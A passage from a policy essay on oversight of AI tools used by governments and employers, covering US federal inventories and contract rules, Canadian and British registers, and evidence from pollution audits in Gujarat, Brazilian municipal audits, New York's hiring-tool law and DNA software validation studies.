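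DHS lists Mobile Fortify as high-impact, but in an earlier inventory it often labeled other tools on OMB's list "determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that the department avoids the stricter category by pointing out that a human reviews the output. Under OMB's text, however, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But the output must also be a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can call a match a lead, as local police do, and argue that the officer's next steps were the real basis.

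Checking an agency's paperwork doesn't establish whether its AI tools work. In February 2026, GAO found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) January AI inventory, but the entries included little about how well the department's enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS fell short of even the minimal federal transparency standards.

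In September 2026 a new directive gave the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer the power to waive any of the department's internal AI rules, including its prohibitions. OMB's waivers must be certified annually and summarized publicly. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that the new power has "no expiration date" and requires no public notice. Waivers under the directive must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper they can't exempt the department from M-25-21.

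The high-impact category is also shrinking in hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). However, OMB's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

### A standard contract clause

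The other recent change puts duties on sellers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's buying, issued a contract clause for chatbots and other products built on large language models. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several terms that resemble those in the first table.

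The government may run automated tests of a model for truthfulness, bias and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The seller must report any change that materially degrades performance within seven days. This duty is useful, but it doesn't cover a model that was bad from the start. Sellers must also make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, which is a far weaker requirement than a stated error limit. If the government ends a contract because of the seller's failure, the seller is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order, and the taxpayer pays the rest.

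GSA's AI contract clause overrides conflicting terms in the seller's user agreement, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That helps because sellers would normally use a standard user agreement to disclaim responsibility for errors. But the clause gives agencies the right to test without requiring them to do so, and it doesn't cover a face search or fraud score that uses no language model.

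### Canada and Britain

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and federal departments have had to follow it for new systems since April 2020. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that rates the system's impact from level I to level IV, and publish the result. It must also test for unintended bias and, above level I, get an expert review.

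Departments have published few assessments. In April 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tried. Departments had published about 18 assessments by then. The real compliance rate is higher than these figures suggest, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions, and some of the 303 tools had no such role or were older than the directive. The government's own register, launched in November 2025, lists more than 400 AI systems. Neither register shows how many systems should have had an assessment, so they can't be used to calculate the true rate.

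Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in November 2021, involves only disclosure. A department describes what a tool does, how people use its output, and what is known about its performance and risks. It can comply even if it reports that it knows very little about either. The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, 32 of 87 government bodies had already said they were using AI, many of them for more than one purpose. More records have followed. Police forces may publish records but don't have to.

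Canada's rule requires more than Britain's and has produced few documents relative to the number of known tools. The American rules have produced thousands of inventory entries, but these contain little about accuracy. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the typical American entry for describing the tool in a single sentence. Listing a tool takes less work than testing it, and agencies have done more listing than testing.

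### Did errors fall?

All these counts measure paperwork. Testing whether a purchasing rule makes tools more accurate would require error rates from before and after the rule, which the inventories don't contain. M-25-22 applies only to tenders issued after a certain date, so a researcher could run the same test on tools that agencies bought shortly before and shortly after that date. However, an agency that expected trouble complying could have rushed its purchases through before the rule applied.

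*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), by Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel, compared Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard with similar cities that had no such rule. In the cities with the rule, private developers sought the same certification more often, and more local professionals trained in the standard. A public buyer can therefore change what a whole market supplies. But the study counted certificates and did not measure energy bills, and a rule that requires AI test reports could similarly produce many reports but few better tools.

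### Rules without a penalty

M-25-21 has a severe sanction, the loss of the tool, but the agency has to impose it on itself. GAO and inspectors general can embarrass an agency, but they can't shut off its tools. After an earlier GAO review of AI inventories and other requirements, only ten of the 19 agencies that received recommendations fully agreed with them.

One remedy is to bar an agency's finance office from paying an invoice for a high-impact tool until a test report is on file. This would give the seller a strong incentive to make sure the report is produced. The finance office would also need a way to tell a report of a local test from a sales brochure, since otherwise marketing material could satisfy the requirement.

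Exemptions leave out many of the most consequential tools. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact rules, and neither they nor the Pentagon have to publish an inventory. Federal law enforcement is covered, and face matching is explicitly listed as a high-impact use. The larger gap is that these memoranda bind only federal agencies, while most American policing is state and local. Publishing a tool's error rate might help people evade it, which is a fair reason to keep some test results confidential but not to skip the tests.

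### Small buyers and reluctant sellers

Testing takes skills that buyers often lack. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* reports that even federal agencies have talent gaps. A suburban police department has no one with the skills to test these tools. Buyers can pool the work, as British police forces in effect did when the Home Office paid to test the face search system they share.

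Twenty departments could pool 15 searches each to reach the 300 that an error limit of 1% requires. But the result would be an average, and one department with poor cameras could have a far higher error rate without anyone noticing. A shared laboratory could prepare the method and software, and each department could then run a smaller test on its own images, which would at least catch a gross failure.

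Buyers also repeat each other's mistakes if they don't share what went wrong. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to later ones. A shared record of failed trials would be especially valuable.

Sellers may refuse strict terms. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw its AI contract clause and that Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of it. These companies were commenting on the June 2026 draft, in which GSA had already softened the terms. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), that draft capped liability, gave sellers a chance to fix a failure before losing a contract, and exempted trade secrets from the duty to hand over documents. The trade secret exemption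 could keep an auditor from seeing how a tool works, though not from testing its output.

Some of the objections improved the clause. Earlier drafts had required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", and *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman's reaction to the removal of most of that language. Tillipman considered the requirement unworkable both technically and as a contract term. A seller can't promise to meet a standard that nobody can measure. An error rate on an agreed set of cases is much easier to write into a contract and enforce.

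The federal government could win a right to test and suspend because it is a very large customer. A town of 15,000 people lacks that bargaining power, but it can use terms that others have negotiated. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies led by the city of San José, publishes a model agreement and a fact sheet on which sellers state how they tested their product. The European Union has model clauses for public buyers, developed from a set written for Amsterdam. If enough towns use the same document, a seller's lawyers have to review it only once, and a seller that refuses it loses more than one small contract.

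## Experiments and compliance studies on audits

Under the purchasing rules, agencies mostly checked their own tools and filled in the forms themselves. Audit mandates are meant to improve on this by requiring an outside auditor. But the audited organisation normally chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a customer by reporting bad news. How much this distorts audits of AI tools is hard to tell, because nobody knows the tools' true error rates. The distortion is easier to detect in audits of factory pollution, because a second team can measure the pollution independently.

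### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme was strict on paper, since the regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

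Before they began the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) learned that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the pollution audit reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. Manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the regulator never acted on the reports. In 2010 the judges kept the scheme and ordered the regulator to act on them, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

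The economists worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They changed the terms of the audit for two years at about half of the plants, chosen at random.

| | Normal system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random fifth of them again without warning |
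| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the colleges' |

The colleges typically repeated the auditor's measurements within a couple of weeks of the visit, a step called a back-check. Near the end of the experiment, they also back-checked some plants audited under the normal system, so the economists could compare auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions in both groups.

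Under the normal system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

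The changed system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 29% of all readings to 5%. Better auditors can't explain the result, because some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants with the new terms.

Plants in the changed group also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell by nearly half, though they had reason to think those readings were real.

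Honest audits reduced pollution where plants expected a serious penalty. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the number of plants meeting the legal limits barely rose. Those plants had the most reason to expect a penalty, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over it.

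Every plant in the changed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part of it worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors in the comparison group became more accurate after a surprise back-check. This suggests that the bonus and the back-checks may each have helped, but both findings rest on weaker comparisons than the randomized one.

About three in ten plants filed no audit, usually claiming that the scheme didn't cover them. The changed system had no clear effect on that share. It improved the reports that plants did file, but a plant could still avoid an honest auditor by not filing, and some of the most polluting plants seem to have done so.

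Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor plants can influence who audits whom.

### Random audits of Brazilian towns

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors visit for a week or two to check the accounts and whether the school or clinic in the paperwork exists. The auditors are well-paid civil servants hired through competitive exams. Their head office decides which projects they inspect, publishes the results and sends them to prosecutors.

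By 2015, the audit lottery had selected some municipalities more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities on their second or later audit with others being audited for the first time in the same round. Because the lottery chose both groups, the main difference between them was the earlier audit. The previously audited municipalities had about 8% fewer acts of corruption.

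The 8% drop in corruption is modest, but it probably understates the programme's effect, because officials in the comparison towns could learn from their neighbours' audits. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in places without local media.

Avis and colleagues also found that an audit raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police raid or a mayor's conviction, by 20%. Using a model of how mayors decide whether to steal, they estimated that fear of legal consequences explained 72% of the drop, and voters' reactions much less. Unlike the 8%, the 72% depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits what happened in Gujarat.

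Past audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, which the auditors recorded separately from corruption. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied the same programme's effect on civil servants. They found that management improved for about four years after an audit, but only in highly corrupt municipalities. They found no other improvement.

### From chimneys to software

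The Gujarat result on auditors should carry over fairly well to AI. An audit firm that depends on a software company for repeat business has the same reason to be lenient as one that depends on a dye factory. Back-checks are possible too, because a second laboratory can rerun the tool on the same cases and compare error rates.

A repeat test to check an auditor's work should use the same cases as the original if possible. With new cases, a face search tool whose true false-candidate rate is 5% could score 3% in one test of 300 searches and 7% in the next by chance alone, which would make an honest auditor look careless. The Gujarat scheme faced a similar problem because pollution varies from day to day, so it judged each auditor on the average of many readings.

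The effect on the plants is harder to generalize to AI tools. Pollution has a legal limit, and the regulator was already closing plants that far exceeded it. Few AI tools have a legal maximum error rate, so a truthful report that a sepsis alarm misses two-thirds of cases might have no consequences.

Brazil's null result on mismanagement also suggests that audits may do less to stop the use of unvalidated AI tools than to stop corruption. A mayor who takes bribes knows what he is doing and can stop, but the officials of a badly run town may not know how to improve. A police department with an untested face search tool is usually more like the badly run town. It may buy a test because it fears an audit, but it will still need to learn how to run the test and what to do about the results.

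### New York City's law on hiring tools

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-studied audit mandate for AI. The law and its regulations bar employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

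The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the percentage of a group that the tool selects, divided by the percentage it selects from the most-selected group. For example, if the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 180 women, the rates are 30% and 25%, and the ratio for women is 0.83. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, race, and combinations of the two.

Calculating these ratios doesn't validate a tool, because the auditor doesn't have to find out whether the people the tool rejects would have done the job worse than the people it selects. A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would have ratios close to one but be useless for hiring. The law also sets no minimum ratio, and employers with a bad one only have to publish it.

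*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An employer that has no data of its own can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, so the published ratios may describe applicants for quite different jobs. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They have seen many of these audits because they work for a company that sells audit software, which also gives them a commercial interest.

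The auditor has to be independent, meaning it has no part in making or using the tool and no financial stake in the employer or seller. But the employer or seller can still choose and pay the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat.

### Three hundred and ninety-one websites

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked whether employers were obeying the law. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

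The share of employers breaking the law may be lower than 95%, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, without having to tell anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

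So an employer with no report on its website may use no such software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because an outsider can't tell which is true. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did.

Employers also have a reason to resolve doubts in their own favour. A posted ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under the *Griggs* rule, while the fine for not posting is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so fines for a year could in theory exceed $540,000, but only if the city notices the violations.

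### The Comptroller's review and what changed in 2026

New York City seldom noticed violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

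The department had looked at 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. This second review was close to an unplanned back-check of the first. The 17 instances are only possible violations, since the Comptroller's staff faced the same doubt about which tools the law covers.

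The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the department. Improving the hotline would solve only part of the problem. A Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that applicants often don't know that software is screening them, and that the department had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

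*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the city promised to adopt most of the recommendations. In 2026 the department got a new head, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, says that Levine has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that he is interested in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

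More staff could help substantially if they ask employers directly what software they use, since they can't tell from a website whether an employer that discloses nothing is breaking the law. But the early focus has been on prices and subscriptions as well as algorithms, and the law still lets employers decide whether it covers them.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. In August 2026, another state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the latest annual list included a record number of tools.

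The city could make null compliance visible by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement each year, saying which screening software it uses and, if it considers the software exempt, why. A false statement would be an offence that an inspector could prove. Honest employers would have some extra paperwork, but much less than an audit requires.

### DNA software that met the standard

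Forensic laboratories test their software before using it, partly because judges ask whether they have. One such program, STRmix, analyses crime-scene swabs that contain DNA from several people, and its developers say that 91 American laboratories use it. The program produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed with how probable they are if he didn't. A ratio of one million is strong evidence that he contributed, and a ratio below one is evidence that he didn't.

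Before using such a program on real cases, a laboratory has to run its own validation study. A national standard, ASB 018, has covered these studies since 2020. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five of them as audits, from New York City, Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County in Florida. It finds that all five could count as meeting the standard but left important questions open.

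The most serious gap is that two of the laboratories did not test the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in a sample. An analyst has to make this estimate before running the program, and a wrong one can spoil the result. The two laboratories instead gave the program the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. New York's laboratory let its analysts estimate the number, and they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. In several of these, the program's result counted against someone whose DNA was in the mixture.

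The New York report said that, for some errors, a trained analyst would notice something odd and rerun the program. That may be true, but the laboratory didn't test it. The National Physical Laboratory's test of British face-search software also didn't check whether users would notice errors.

A validation study is also supposed to set limits, for example by showing that the program works on mixtures of up to four people and shouldn't be used beyond that. Judges have excluded results from outside a laboratory's tested range, so these limits can protect defendants. None of the five studies used its errors to set such a limit. The standard requires test samples to represent the laboratory's casework, but doesn't require the laboratory to describe that casework. None of the five studies described it, so an outsider can't check whether the samples were representative.

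Relatives are easier to confuse because their DNA is similar, but only two of the laboratories, Colorado and Maryland, built mixtures specifically to test this. In some cases the developer also seems to have done part of the work. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, the developer had submitted the summary and data, so the report is closer to a seller's test of its own product than it looks.

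Jin and colleagues blame much of this on the standard's wording. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" a subject, which they can do in a sentence. A better rule would specify who has to do what, and how much. For example, it could require at least 40 mixtures for each number of contributors, with the laboratory's own analysts making the estimates.

Some caution is needed about the finding. The researchers deliberately read the standard as permissively as possible, and a strict inspector might have failed some of these studies. Three of the five were older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to meet it. The five were all that a voluntary public collection held, and perhaps a hundred exist. Laboratories that publish their studies are probably more careful than average, so the unpublished studies may be worse, but nobody can check. Two of the researchers regularly testify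 as expert witnesses about such software. Even so, a laboratory can satisfy the standard's text without learning how often its analysts and software together get a case wrong.

Unlike most police departments that use face searches, these laboratories have at least tested their software on samples with known answers.

### Europe's postponed duties and Colorado's law

The European Union's AI Act will require testing on a much larger scale for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring software and most police face searches. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties were delayed partly because the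 technical standards weren't ready.

When the duties begin, a company that sells a high-risk tool will have to test it against measures chosen in advance, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state that level in the instructions. Buyers will then find it harder to claim that no accuracy figure existed. But the Act sets no maximum error rate, and the company's figure may not hold for the buyer's cameras or patients.

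For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the company assesses its own product. Some biometric tools need an outside assessor. The company can normally choose which one, but for police and immigration tools a public authority takes the assessor's place. A company can also decide that a listed product isn't high-risk if the product only does a narrow or preparatory task. It has to write down its reasons, which is more than New York requires of employers.

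Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and kept working on a narrower replacement. The 2024 version relied on an institution's own yearly impact assessment, including the measures it used to judge the tool's performance, and didn't require an outside auditor. An institution that did the paperwork would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, which would have given it more reason to write an assessment than to make it a good one.

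Illinois relies on liability instead of required audits. Since January 2026, state law has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited them from using it in a way that discriminates (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers have to test their software to know whether they are complying, but nobody will ask to see the results until an applicant complains.

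### Who picks, who pays, who checks

The schemes differ most in how much control the audited organisation keeps.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the audit | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, changed system | Random draw | Central pool | Colleges repeat a fifth of the readings | Anything from a letter to closure |
| Brazil | The federal audit office sends its own staff | Federal government | Head office | Publicity, possible prosecution |
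| New York hiring law | Employer or seller | Employer or seller | The city, rarely | Nothing beyond publication |
| DNA laboratories | The laboratory tests itself, sometimes with the developer | The laboratory | A judge, if the defence objects | A court may exclude some results |
| EU, most high-risk tools, from December 2027 | The company assesses itself | The company | National regulators | Orders to fix or withdraw the tool, and fines |

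The evidence is strongest for stopping organisations from choosing and paying their own auditors, and for checking the auditors' work. It supports these measures as a package, and there are good reasons to think they depend on each other. If an organisation still pays a randomly chosen auditor, it can offer a little extra for a favourable report, and if it still chooses an auditor paid from a central pool, it can choose a lenient one.

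India may soon provide evidence of what happens when a government adopts only part of the package. Its 2025 national audit rules assign auditors at random and bar them from having ties to the companies they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

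For AI tools, a regulator could charge sellers or users a fee, put it in a common fund and assign the auditors itself. The fee has to cover the cost of a real test. Gujarat's normal price was too low for that, and auditors covered the shortfall by inventing readings. A small city might also have too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make much difference, while Gujarat had several dozen firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in fields where it takes time to learn a client's business, and hospital software is probably one of them.

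Back-checks don't have to be frequent. Suppose an auditor fakes all 15 of his audits in a year, and each has a one-in-five chance of a back-check. The chance that none is back-checked is 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 3.5%. He still has to lose something when a back-check exposes him, such as his pay or his licence.

The Gujarat economists estimated that the changed system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air, but they call these figures far from definitive. A similar calculation for a face search would require an estimate of how many wrongful arrests an honest audit prevents, and none exists yet.

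The consequences of a bad audit deserve at least as much attention as the choice of auditor. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because they could lose their electricity, and in Brazil the fear of prosecution seems to account for most of the audits' effect. New York's employers risk little more than embarrassment. A regulator for AI tools could suspend any tool that has no audit, and give an institution whose tool performs badly in an audit a fixed time to change the settings, retrain its staff or replace the tool. The regulator should also offer practical help, such as a ready-made set of test cases, because many of these institutions will be more like Brazil's badly managed towns than its corrupt ones.
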